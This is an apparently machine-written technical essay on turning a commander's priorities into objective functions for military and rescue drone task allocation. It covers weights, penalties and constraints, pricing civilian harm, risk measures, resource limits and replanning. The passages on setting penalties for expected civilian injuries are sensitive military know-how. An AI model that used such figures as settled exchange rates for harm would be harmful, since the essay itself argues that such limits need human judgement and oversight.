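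A weighted sum cannot find every plan in a Pareto set. Suppose one plan has a 0.9 chance of success on the search and 0.3 on the relay, a second has the reverse, and a third has 0.55 on both. No plan dominates the third, and a cautious commander might well prefer it. But the first two average 0.6 on each mission, so at least one of them outscores the third whatever the weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about training neural networks, point out that setting minimum levels can reach the plans a weighted sum misses. In this example, only the third plan meets a minimum of 0.5 on each mission. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), a paper on robot routes, describes another remedy, a planner that minimises the largest weighted cost instead of the sum. If the cost is each mission's chance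 of failure and the weights are equal, the largest cost is 0.45 for the third plan and 0.7 for the other two, so the planner chooses the third.

### What "top priority" leaves open

Suppose the commander says that the search is the "top priority". Any weight above 6 makes it the heaviest of the three, but that does not determine which drones are assigned to it.

Swapping A and B, so that A searches, lowers the relay score by 2.4 points and raises the chance of finding the patrol by 0.1. The swap therefore improves the total score only if the search weight is above 24. B searches at a weight of 7, 10 or 23, and would search even at 0, because the other two drones are more useful elsewhere. Raising the weight further once it is above 24 changes nothing, because A is already searching. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) describes the same effect in drone scheduling, where preferences beyond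 the ends of the achievable range stop producing more extreme plans.

Two officers could thus both understand the order correctly but enter "top priority" as 20 and as 30, and so send different drones after the patrol. A better approach would be to ask the commander whether she would give up 40 points of reliability on the radio for 10 more on the search. Her answer decides between the two plans, and she can give it without thinking about weights. Software that takes priorities in plain language, which the Pentagon seeks through its orchestrator competition, would have to ask such a question or guess the answer.

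### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose B's search route crosses a town, where a crash could hurt people, and A's route does not. The planners estimate 0.02 expected injuries per flight, or one injury in fifty such flights on average. They can subtract a penalty for expected injuries from the plan's score or ban flights over the town.

With a penalty of P points per injury, the plan that sends B over the town scores 16.4 − 0.02P, and the best plan that avoids the town scores 15.0. The allocator therefore sends B over the town unless P exceeds 70, which is seven times the value of finding the patrol. A ban rules out the route however much it would add to the score, and here it lowers the score by 1.4 points compared with having no penalty.

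The figure of 70 holds only for these weights. If the relay becomes more important and its weight doubles to 12, the flight over the town is worth 3.8 points more than the alternatives, and the penalty must exceed 190 to prevent it. A penalty of 100 would keep the drones away from the town before the change and let one cross it afterwards, although nobody had reconsidered the risk to the town.

Ramirez and colleagues find the same weakness in machine learning. A penalty specifies a trade-off but does not set the resulting level of harm, so people have to find a suitable number by trial and error. In one example, it took seven rounds of training to find a penalty that removed at least half of a neural network's connections without removing far too many. They also object that penalties weaken accountability. A stated limit is either met or not, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem, whereas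 lowering a penalty "passes for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of settings.

Constraints do not suit every priority. Penalties work better for preferences that are negotiable, constrained problems can be harder to solve, and a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Similarly, a ban on flying over a town keeps the planned route out of it, but a gust could still blow a drone there. A ban also treats a nearly harmless flight like a dangerous one. A limit on total expected injuries takes the difference in risk into account, but it depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

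Some planners use a penalty so large that it works almost like a constraint. In *Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management*, Vescovi, Cestari and colleagues (2026), two of them Italian Air Force officers, plan flying and maintenance for military aircraft. In one set of tests, they give a missed flying-hours target a weight of 100,000, while the other four weights are below 1. The plan misses the target only when that is unavoidable, and the solver still returns a plan when the fleet is in bad shape. That is sensible for flying hours, but if the limit protects people, a commander would probably rather be told that no acceptable plan exists.

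### The dispute over pricing civilian harm

The injuries in the town would be accidents, but when a mission uses force, the law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes this rule of proportionality. An allocator could include both the harm and the advantage in its objective function, though people who work on military AI disagree about whether it should.

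The argument for expressing priorities as numbers is that people make these trade-offs anyway, and numbers make them visible. A formula that leaves out injuries gives them a weight of zero. A planner who accepts the flight over the town, and agrees with the other weights, is counting an injury as a loss of at most 70 points.

There is good evidence that written formulas can reveal prices nobody meant to set. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the scoring formulas that researchers had published for training self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine formulas they could check gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each formula favoured staying parked, and by their rough estimate none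 of the nine demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's. (One came from a racing game, so the comparison is unfair to it.)

The same test works on an allocator. At a penalty of 100 points per injury, a plan otherwise worth 16.4 points scores better than leaving every drone on the ground as long as it carries fewer than 0.164 expected injuries, or about one injury in six operations. Few commanders would knowingly accept that risk for a search, a radio relay and a road survey, and they can use this calculation to see what risk the penalty allows before any drone flies.

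Critics reply that the legal judgement depends on context and cannot be reduced to a fixed exchange rate. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments in military* (2023) reports Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that these systems currently cannot make the contextual, qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, says that the law relies on the fairly subjective standard of a "reasonable commander" and allows her considerable latitude, whereas software needs precise parameters. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, warns that numbers often overshadow humanitarian concerns.

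The case for explicit numbers is weaker than it first looks. A single decision reveals only an upper or lower limit on the weight a commander gives one priority relative to another. If she accepts a flight over a town when a patrol is freezing but refuses it in summer, she isn't being inconsistent, because the relevant circumstances have changed. People can scrutinise priorities expressed as numbers only if the numbers are disclosed. Gladun, Khala and Volkov publish an objective function for a drone swarm, with weights for time, energy and the suitability of each drone, but they don't report the values they used. Explicit numbers also don't necessarily make people more careful. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on moral responsibility for civilian harm, argues that parameters coded into AI can make incidental killing seem more acceptable or less.

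The critics are right to object to fixed rates, because the military advantage of the same mission can change within an hour. Officers could set a new rate for each operation, but to choose it they would have to weigh that operation's circumstances, which is the judgement the critics want people to make.

Attempts to automate the judgement can easily let irrelevant factors into the score. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers propose a framework for building the rules of war into military AI, organised around the assessments commanders already make before using force. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI agent assessing proportionality together and gives the result as a score with a legal pass mark. In volatile surroundings with many civilians, the score is positive for only 44 per cent of the mission, and the team has to delay, replan or abort. The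 score falls partly because trust between the human and the AI collapses, which should not affect a comparison of civilian harm with military advantage.

Still, the critics' argument does not justify leaving harm out of the allocator altogether, because without a term or limit for injuries, a route over the town scores the same as a route around it. Estimating harm is also separate from weighting it, and the commander needs to know about the 0.02 expected injuries whether or not the allocator multiplies them by 70.

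It is better for people to decide first which risks are acceptable and enter those decisions as hard constraints. A penalty then ranks only the remaining plans, and can push the allocator towards less harm than the limits allow. One of the critics' concerns remains, which is that staff may come to treat anything under a limit as approved. HCSS objects to numeric thresholds as well as to statistical models. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) holds that people must weigh a system's results against the situation at the time, which usually means some human control. People also need to reassess limits set earlier against the current situation.

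### Objectives that measure the wrong thing

A planner can choose the weights carefully and still maximise the wrong quantity. Suppose a drone is looking for a missing patrol and can search either 12 square kilometres of open plain or 4 of wooded valley before its battery runs down. The patrol is on the plain with probability 0.2 and in the valley with probability 0.8. If the drone searches the right area, it spots the patrol with probability 0.9 on the plain but only 0.5 under the valley's trees. An allocator that maximises the area covered sends the drone to the plain, where its chance of finding the patrol is 0.18, instead of the valley, where it is 0.40.

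Gladun and colleagues suggest maximising the area covered in emergencies, which usually rises with the number of people found. But when software optimises a substitute for the real goal, it can improve the substitute without advancing the goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, drones that fly higher and faster cover more ground but may see less of what is on it.

Mendes Pedro and Schulte (2025), in *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions*, choose the better measure of an area search, the probability that the drones detect everything they are looking for. The system they are designing, for a military helicopter pilot who also directs drones, plans routes to maximise that probability within a time limit. The pilot chooses the place and whether the search is urgent, then approves the plan or asks for another. In 2025 the system was still a concept,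 and German Army pilots had yet to test it in a simulator. The probability is harder to calculate than the area covered, which a drone can log. Nobody in the air knows how many people remain undetected, so the planner has to estimate where they might be and how well the cameras will see them.

Researchers often write formulas that reward a supposed means to an end instead of the end itself. Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of 19 publications on self-driving cars. Some formulas rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. The paper also lists other mistakes, such as leaving out something people care about or counting the same thing twice. If an allocator subtracts points for flight time and again for the battery charge used in flight, it will avoid distant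 missions more than anyone intended.

A wrong sign in a formula can reverse a commander's priority. Gladun and colleagues print a formula in which each drone's suitability for a task adds to the total that the allocator minimises. If a high number means a suitable drone, the allocator will favour unsuitable ones. This may be a misprint, or low numbers may mean suitable drones on their scale. A reader cannot tell which from the formula alone, and an officer who saw only the finished plan would have even less information to judge by.

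### Getting weights from commanders

The simplest way to get weights is to ask people for ratings. Another is to infer the weights from people's choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses ratings to plan outpatient clinics and observed choices to plan emergency departments, and treats the weights as uncertain in both cases. Its respondents were AI agents standing in for people, so it is better evidence about the methods than about how an officer would answer.

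Choosing between two complete plans is often easier than rating missions. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers preferences from such comparisons and recommends showing people pairs that differ clearly. In the three-drone example, one comparison shows whether the commander values the search at more or less than four times the relay. She values it at less if she prefers B on the search and A on the relay, and at more if she prefers the reverse.

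Evenly spaced weights can produce several near-identical plans to show the commander and miss others entirely. In the three-drone example, search weights of 5, 10, 15 and 20 would all give her the same plan. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes a method for giving the operators of a delivery robot fleet a choice of distinct plans. In its illustration, two robots can deliver quickly through a busy lobby, avoid the lobby and arrive late, or cross it just once. The method tries a new weight midway between two earlier ones whose results differ most. Because delivery requests arrive at random, it also drops plans whose results differ by no more than chance would explain.

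Published studies of commanders setting weights are hard to find. The nearest military evidence comes from Vescovi and colleagues' work on aircraft maintenance. They say that choosing weights is the main burden on the user and is hard even for experts, because the five aims are so interdependent. Their method starts from the outcomes planners want, which are a steady spread of aircraft approaching their major inspections and no empty maintenance bays. The software tries a set of weights, solves the planning problem, measures how far the plan is from those outcomes, and uses the result to choose the next set. For a fleet in poor condition, the software set the weight on keeping the bays full at 0.924, whereas a person had chosen 0.4.

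This saves work, but it does not remove the need for a human choice. To combine the two outcomes into one measure, the authors multiply the figure for empty bays by 10,000, a number they chose and kept the same in all their tests. That weight still determines how the outcomes compare, but it is now inside the measure, where fewer people will look for it.

Adjusting weights until the plans look right carries a different risk, because weights tuned for one situation may fail in another. An allocator tuned on exercises in open country, for example, might do badly in a flooded valley. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their weights this way.

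### Sensitivity analysis

Since nobody can be sure of the weights, it helps to know which errors would matter. Sensitivity analysis asks how far each number can move before the best plan changes. For the three drones, changing one number at a time and leaving out the town, the answers are:

| Number | Value used | The best plan changes if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the search | 10 | above 24 |
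| Weight of the relay | 6 | below 2.5 |
| Weight of the survey | 4 | never |
| B's chance of finding the patrol | 0.8 | below 0.66 |
| A's chance of keeping the radio link | 0.8 | below about 0.57 |
| A's chance of finding the patrol | 0.9 | never |

Debating the weight of the road survey would waste the staff's time. A would be worth more on the relay even if it were certain to find the patrol. It would be more useful to check whether B's camera is as good as the planners think, because a drop from 0.8 to 0.65 would change the plan.

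Testing one weight at a time can miss combinations that change the plan. Setting the search weight to 15 doesn't change the plan, and neither does setting the relay weight to 3.5, but doing both does, because the search then counts more than four times as much as the relay. It is safer to give each weight a range and test the combinations. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) accepts weights as ranges. In one of its cases, a drone watches a road network under a human operator whose workload and fatigue can affect the mission, and the software has to balance the mission's duration against its risk.

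Suppose the three-drone commander gives only ranges, valuing the search at 8 to 15 and the relay at 4 to 8, with the survey still at 4. The search is then worth at most 3.75 times the relay, and the same plan is best throughout these ranges, so she doesn't need to give more exact figures. If she raises the upper limit for the search to 20, the best plan depends on where her real priorities lie within the ranges. The allocator should then show her both plans and what she would give up by choosing each.

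## Risk, scarce resources and time

The scores in the three-drone example are averages. The best plan averages 16.4 points, but each mission either succeeds or fails, so the plan might earn all 20 points or none. Two plans with the same average can differ greatly in how badly they might turn out, and the averages depend on chances of success that someone had to estimate. The example also leaves out batteries, radio capacity and time limits.

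### Four different risks

An operation can go wrong in four ways. The mission may fail, the operator may lose a drone, a bystander may come to harm, or the plan may rest on wrong information. A plan that lowers one of these risks can raise another, so planners need to consider each risk separately.

Accidents at light shows illustrate the difference. The drones in these shows follow programmed paths without an allocator, but public investigators have examined several shows that went wrong. In Orlando in December 2024, a drone from a 500-drone show hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, while most of the other drones finished the show. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The show was also misaligned by 7 degrees, which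 brought the boundary of the flying area too close to the audience. After a reboot, the systems had shown green for every drone the crew launched.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) records that another show, in Sydney in May 2026, lost 89 drones without injuring anyone. The Orlando show lost only about fifty but did injure someone, so a comparison based on drones lost would rank the more harmful show as the better one.

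Wrong information often causes the other risks. An allocator can count expected injuries or lost drones and limit both, but it cannot detect errors in its table of scores from the table alone.

### Four ways to judge an uncertain plan

The points $S(x)$ that plan $x$ earns depend on circumstances such as weather and equipment faults. Suppose there are several possible scenarios, and that scenario $k$ has probability $q_k$ and gives the plan $S_k(x)$ points.

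Expected value is the measure used so far. The allocator looks for

$$\max_x \; E[S(x)] = \max_x \sum_k q_k \, S_k(x)$$

which means choosing the plan that would do best on average if the commander could repeat the operation many times. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether passengers would be happy in a self-driving car if they heard only that its average behaviour is not to crash.

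Worst-case planning ignores the probabilities and judges each plan by its worst scenario:

$$\max_x \; \min_k \; S_k(x)$$

This can be far too cautious. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

A chance constraint puts a cap on the probability of failure. The allocator maximises the average score, but only among plans that meet the condition

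$$P(S(x) < s) \le \alpha$$

This constraint caps the plan's chance of scoring below the acceptable minimum s at α. A constraint of the same form can cap the chance of other bad events, such as a drone coming down in a town.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks at how bad the bad cases are. It uses the value at risk, $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, which is the score that marks off the worst fraction α of results. Zhou and Tokekar (2021), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Planning in Uncertain and Adversarial Environments*, a review of the field, define CVaR for a score as

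$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(S(x)) = E\,[\,S(x) \mid S(x) \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(S(x))\,]$$

With α at 0.2, CVaR is the average score over the worst fifth of cases, and the allocator picks the plan with the highest such average. *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles using Uncertain Perception* (2020) explains that CVaR approaches the worst case as α nears 0 and equals the expected value when α is 1.

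A cap on the probability that costs pass a threshold ignores how far they pass it, whereas CVaR takes this into account. Majumdar and Pavone show the same weakness in value at risk by comparing the possible costs of two robots. One robot costs 1 or 2, with a probability of 0.4 each, or 3, with a probability of 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30 per cent level, the value at risk is 2 for the first robot and 1.99 for the second, so a planner who minimises value at risk picks the robot that could cost ten billion. Banking regulators on the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in their guidelines in 2014.

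Some planners penalise variability by adding a multiple of the variance to the average cost. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a robot using this measure rejects a controller whose cost is never higher than the alternative's and is sometimes lower, because the alternative's cost varies less.

### The three drones with an uncertain search

Suppose B's camera is new, and the staff know only that its chance of finding the patrol is between 0.6 and 0.9. The plan in which B searches, A relays and C surveys is worth 8.4 points plus ten times that chance, or between 14.4 and 17.4 points. The plan in which A searches, B relays and C surveys is worth 15.0 points however well B's camera works.

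Worst-case planning compares 14.4 with 15.0 and puts A on the search. The plans are equally good when B's chance is 0.66, the break-even point from the sensitivity analysis. The other measures need probabilities as well as a range. If the staff consider every value between 0.6 and 0.9 equally likely, the comparison looks like this:

| Measure | B searches | A searches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
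| Expected value | 15.9 | 15.0 | B |
| Worst case | 14.4 | 15.0 | A |
| At most a 10% chance of a score below 15 | 20% chance, not allowed | No chance, allowed | A |
| CVaR, worst fifth of cases | 14.7 | 15.0 | A |

(Each score is still an average over success and failure. Only the uncertainty about B's camera varies here.)

The result depends on the settings as much as on the measure. A cap of 25 per cent instead of 10 would allow B to search, and CVaR would also favour B if it averaged over more than the worst 40 per cent of cases. Someone has to choose these numbers, which, like the weights, reflect a commander's priorities.

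If B's chance is really 0.9, the cautious plan gives up 2.4 points, whereas putting B on the search can lose at most 0.6. A commander who wanted to limit her largest possible regret would choose B for the search.

Different risks call for different measures. Losses of cheap drones average out over many operations, so expected value is a reasonable measure for them. A search for a freezing patrol happens once, which is an argument for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. For bystanders, a cap on the probability of harm is a natural hard constraint, but it needs a limit on severity as well, because under the cap alone a 1 per cent chance of hurting one person counts the same as a 1 per cent chance of hurting fifty.

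Sometimes the cautious choice is certain to fail. Suppose a relay needs 10 megabits per second, and one pair of drones always provides 9 while another provides anything from 4 to 13. The second pair has a lower average, but only it can meet the requirement. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (2021) develops an allocator that switches to riskier teams when safer ones are unlikely to meet a minimum requirement. This reasoning applies to the mission's success and does not justify exposing bystanders to more risk.

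Researchers have built several of these measures into allocators. *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty* (2021) schedules teams whose abilities are uncertain and minimises CVaR. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) gives each group of robots an "uncertainty budget". The solver looks for the fastest schedule whose total uncertainty stays within the budget, so it cannot save time by filling the schedule with uncertain tasks.

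### Overconfident estimates and shared failures

Worst-case planning protects only against the worst case within the range the staff set. If they had put B's chance between 0.7 and 0.9, the plan with B on the search would have scored at least 15.4, and even the most cautious planner would have chosen it.

Overconfidence gets worse when the allocator has many options. Suppose ten drones each have a true 0.7 chance of completing a search, and the staff's estimate for each is randomly either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The estimates are right on average, but the allocator picks a drone with the highest estimate. In 999 cases out of a thousand that estimate is 0.8, so the predicted chance of success is almost always too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and the usual remedy is to move extreme estimates towards the average before comparing them.

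CVaR gives some protection against wrong probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone show that it belongs to a class of risk measures that equal the expected value under the least favourable probabilities in a certain set. The protection covers only errors that stay within that set.

Adding drones can raise or lower the chance of success, depending on whether the mission needs all of them. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares an "efficient" with a "robust" strategy. With one drone, both give the same route and chance of success. As the number of drones grows, the chance rises under the robust strategy and generally falls under the efficient one. As an illustration, if each of four drones works with probability 0.9, the mission succeeds with probability 0.66 if it needs all four and 0.9999 if it needs only one.

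The figure of 0.9999 is for drones that fail independently. If the only thing that can stop them is radio interference that hits all four together, the probability is 0.9, the same as for one drone. Majumdar and Pavone require any sensible measure of risk to show no benefit from spreading risk across two robots whose costs always rise and fall together.

The Melbourne light show of July 2023 is an extreme case of many drones failing from the same cause. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reports that 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour. If each drone had independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing, about fifty would have fallen, and losing even a hundred would have been almost impossible. But all the drones had the same wind limit of 15.6 knots, and they all flew into wind that was more than twice that speed in the show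 area.

The crew were also too confident in their estimate of the wind. Their last readings before launch were 12 to 14 knots, within the limit, but they took them at ground level. The pilot had remarked that nobody had tested for gusts at the altitude of the show. Once the drones were up, the control computer displayed the wind speed affecting them, but it did not warn that the speed was over the limit, and the pilot did not know the display existed.

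Drones can also fail together for reasons other than weather. The festival's organisers blamed the Sydney losses on an unforeseen change in radio conditions after take-off, according to GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*, but official investigators have not yet published their findings. An allocator adds other shared causes of failure, since one wrong figure for a camera affects every drone that carries it. Planners can account for shared failures by testing each plan against scenarios that affect many drones at once, such as fog in the valley or a jammed frequency, instead of giving each drone a separate chance of failure.

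### Battery, payload, bandwidth and reserves

An allocator that leaves out batteries will assign missions that no drone can finish. Let $e_{ij}$ be the energy drone i needs for mission j, $E_i$ its battery charge and $r_i$ the charge it must keep for a safe return. Let $b_j$ be the radio capacity that mission j uses and B the total available. Two more hard constraints then read

$$\sum_j e_{ij} x_{ij} \le E_i - r_i \text{ for every drone } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij} \le B.$$

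No drone may use more energy than it can spare, and the missions together must not overload the radio link. If the link carries 10 megabits per second and each video feed takes 4, only two drones can send live video at once, however many drones are free.

The energy figures are hard to estimate accurately. In *Distributed Adaptive Multi-Drone Coordination At Scale*, a thesis on traffic monitoring and deliveries, Qin (2025) criticises existing models for overlooking or oversimplifying drone weight, payload and the location of charging points, all of which affect how much work a drone can do.

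The number of drones needed to maintain a continuous radio relay depends heavily on flying, travel and charging times. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes, keeps 8 minutes in reserve, and needs 6 minutes to reach its post and 6 to return, leaving 20 minutes on station. If charging takes an hour, each drone can repeat its shift only every 92 minutes, so the relay needs five drones. A heavier radio that cuts flying time by a fifth, to 32 minutes, leaves only 12 minutes on station and raises the number of drones needed to seven.

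Payload also limits which drones can do which missions. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, model drones that take supplies to people stranded after a disaster. Each drone carries either medicine or food and can make only a set number of deliveries. The model rules out assigning a food drone to a medicine task, even a nearby one.

The model also has to account for drones held in reserve. Suppose ten drones each have a 5 per cent chance of dropping out during an operation. The chance that at least one drops out is 40 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 9 per cent, so a single spare would be enough in most cases in which drones drop out. But a drone on the ground adds nothing to the score, so an allocator that maximises the score will launch the spare whenever there is a mission left for it. To keep the spare in reserve, the planner has to make the reserve a hard constraint or enter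 it as a mission with its own weight.

Some researchers treat full use of the swarm as a success. Feng (2026), in *Task allocation algorithm for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle group monitoring*, reports a resource utilisation rate of 99.8 per cent and an allocation time of 3.9 seconds. An operator may want such high utilisation for a routine survey, but where drones are likely to fail, it leaves few spares to replace them.

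Robots held in reserve can do other work in the meantime. Rossano and colleagues consider tasks that may turn out to need an extra skill. Sending two robots to every such task is wasteful, but waiting until the need is certain can take too long. Their allocator assigns robots with the scarce skill to other work near the tasks that may need them. In simulated disaster relief, this raised the expected value of the mission by up to 15 per cent compared with sending two robots to each of those tasks.

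### Deadlines, order and delay

When drones fly several missions in turn, the allocator has to work out when each one begins. Liu and Zhang calculate a drone's arrival at its k-th task as

$$a_k = a_{k-1} + s_{k-1} + \frac{d_k}{v}, \qquad a_k \le D_k$$

where $a_{k-1}$ is its arrival at the previous task, $s_{k-1}$ the time it spends working there, $d_k$ the distance between the two places, v its speed and $D_k$ the deadline. A delay at one stop thus carries over to all the later ones.

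The order of missions can determine whether a plan works. Suppose a drone has to start inspecting a bridge within 15 minutes and reach a village within 30. Both are 10 minutes from the base and 8 minutes from each other, and each job takes 10 minutes. If the drone starts with the bridge, it gets there after 10 minutes and reaches the village after 28, so it meets both deadlines. If it starts with the village, it reaches the bridge 13 minutes late.

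A time window sets an earliest start as well as a latest one. A drone that arrives early has to wait, and hovering drains its battery. Missions that need two drones at once, such as taking bearings on a radio beacon from two sides, also require arrival times that differ by no more than a set margin. If one drone is late, the other has to wait for it, and both may miss their next deadline.

When travel times are uncertain, sending spare drones to the same destination can shorten the wait for the first to arrive. Zhou and Tokekar describe work by Amanda Prorok that does this with robots. If a trip takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, one drone arrives after 20 minutes on average. With two drones on independent routes, the first arrives after 15 minutes on average, and with three, after 12.5, so each additional drone saves less time than the one before.

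Deadlines suit missions that lose all their value at a definite moment, but many lose it gradually. A planner can multiply the weight of a mission by a factor that falls with time, for example

$$w(t) = w \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

where h is the time in which the mission loses half its value. Suppose the search for the patrol loses half its value every hour because of the cold. Drone A, with a 0.9 chance of success, needs an hour to get there and is worth 4.5 points. Drone B, with a 0.8 chance, needs a quarter of an hour and is worth 6.7, so the less capable drone is the better choice.

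The same formula gives the value lost to computing time. If every mission loses value at this rate, three minutes of extra calculation lower the score by about 3.4 per cent, so they are worthwhile only if they produce a plan that is more than about 3.5 per cent better.

Liu and Zhang's ideal plan first completes as many tasks as possible before their deadlines, and only then minimises the sum of the arrival times. Completing one more task therefore outweighs any delay within the deadlines.

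### When to replan, and how far ahead

The allocator computes the first plan from information that soon goes out of date, so designers have to decide which changes will trigger a new one. *HULK* (2026), a system for large robot teams, replans when the teams have finished more than half of their assigned tasks, when somebody adds a mission, or when a team finds that it cannot carry out its part. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) describes a method for teams of people and robots. This method replans if the current plan becomes impossible or its expected quality drops below a set level.

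Other systems update much more often. *Dynamic and Distributed Optimization for the Allocation of Aerial Swarm Vehicles* (Hughes, Larkin and colleagues, 2022), from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes software that matches drones to places where they take sensor readings. Each reading changes the importance of the remaining places, and a drone may have to land for a new battery. The software therefore keeps calculating throughout the flight and settles on a new match after each change.

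A drone becoming available can also trigger reassignment. In a simulation from *Fault Tolerant Dynamic Task Assignment for UAV-based Search Teams* (2024), one of two drones was unavailable at first, so the other started on the goals alone. When the missing drone became available, it took over the second goal and the other drone moved on to the third.

When an unexpected event disrupts a plan, a planner can repair only the affected parts. *D-ITAGS* (2022) tested this method on 500 simulated rescue problems. The repaired plans were about as good as plans computed from scratch, and the repairs were significantly faster.

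The planner also has to choose a planning horizon, which is how far ahead to plan. A long horizon makes the calculation harder and fills the later part of the schedule with guesses, while a short one can use up resources that the swarm will need soon. For the relay that needs five drones in rotation, an allocator that plans only 20 minutes ahead may leave one drone at the relay post and send every charged drone to survey roads. No drone is then ready to take over when the relay drone has to return. The horizon should cover at least one full rotation, even if the allocator revises the plan every few minutes.

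Risk measures can also give inconsistent verdicts over time. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which CVaR rejects a plan at the start but would accept it one step later, whatever happened in between. A commander could be told before take-off that a plan is too risky and a minute later that it is acceptable, without any good news in between. Applying the measure step by step removes the contradiction, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

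### How to stop plans from flickering

Frequent replanning can make drones switch back and forth between jobs. Suppose B's estimated chance of finding the patrol moves between 0.65 and 0.67 as the light changes. Each time it crosses 0.66, the best plan swaps A's and B's jobs. The two drones could spend the afternoon flying between the hills and the ridge.

The usual remedy is to charge the new plan for every change:

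$$\max_x \; S(x) - c \cdot n(x)$$

Here n(x) is the number of drones whose mission differs from the current plan, and c is the penalty in points for each change. *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* (2020) calls the number of agents that change tasks the switching cost. If c is 0.5, swapping A and B incurs a penalty of 1 point. Small changes in the light then no longer cause a swap, because B replaces A on the search only if B's chance rises above 0.76, and A replaces B only if B's chance falls below 0.56.

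*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) applies separate penalties for changing a robot's task and changing its timetable, and fixes every task that a robot has already begun. Liu and Zhang similarly lock a drone's current job and the last part of its approach. They found this necessary because drones that have been out of contact have often chosen the same task. If the drones resolve the conflict by comparing their current bids, they ignore the distance each has already flown, and the drone that loses the task may be too late to do another.

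Stability has a cost. With B's chance at 0.75, the swap would gain 0.9 points and the allocator would not make it. That is tolerable for a radio relay or a road survey, but a change that keeps a drone away from people should not have to earn back a switching cost. Limits that protect people therefore need to be hard constraints. (Some changes may also need a commander's fresh approval.)

### Losing the relay

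In the original example, with B's chance back at 0.8, the best plan sends B to search, A to relay and C to survey. Suppose A fails in flight. The allocator then compares the ways to assign the two remaining drones to the three missions. Sending B to search and C to survey scores 8.0 + 3.6 = 11.6 points, while sending B to search and C to relay scores 8.0 + 3.0 = 11.0. No other plan scores more than 7.4.

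The allocator therefore drops the relay. The relay has a higher weight than the survey, 6 against 4, but C is so much better at surveying that the relay's weight would have to exceed 7.2 before the allocator reassigned C to it. A penalty for switching tasks further favours dropping the relay, because B and C can then continue their current tasks.

If the commander supervises the drones over that relay, the plan with the highest score cuts her off from them. She may have chosen the weight of 6 because headquarters wanted to talk to the patrol. The formula doesn't include her own need for the link, to watch the search and stop it if necessary. She has gone from being on the loop to relying on whatever limits she set before take-off, though nobody decided that she should.

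Requiring the relay as a hard constraint prevents this and lowers the score by just 0.6 points here. It does not guarantee a connection, since C has only a 0.5 chance of keeping the link. If the commander requires a chance of at least 0.7, no plan can meet the requirement, because only A could reach that level. The allocator should report this, and the drones need instructions for that case, such as returning home.

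The problem is worse because A was carrying the link, so the commander may lose contact just as the allocator starts to replan. She then cannot see or veto the new plan. In Melbourne, the pilot's order to hold position reached only the drones still connected to the control computer, and within about a minute the computer had lost contact with almost 400 of them.

Supervision thus uses the same resources as the missions, so the model has to include it. It needs drones for the relay, a share of the radio capacity, and time. If a commander needs two minutes to read a revised plan, the drones need enough battery to wait for her, and the schedule has to allow for the delay. *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (2022) shows that an allocator can plan for supervision. It schedules watching a robot as a job with a start and an end, which takes up part of the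 person's day. When the person in one experiment asked to skip a task to reduce their workload, the software redistributed the work and showed them the new plan.

Researchers have also included the radio link in task assignment. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) describes a method by Kopeikin and colleagues that assigns tasks and creates relays in a single process, so that some drones keep the rest in contact with the ground station.

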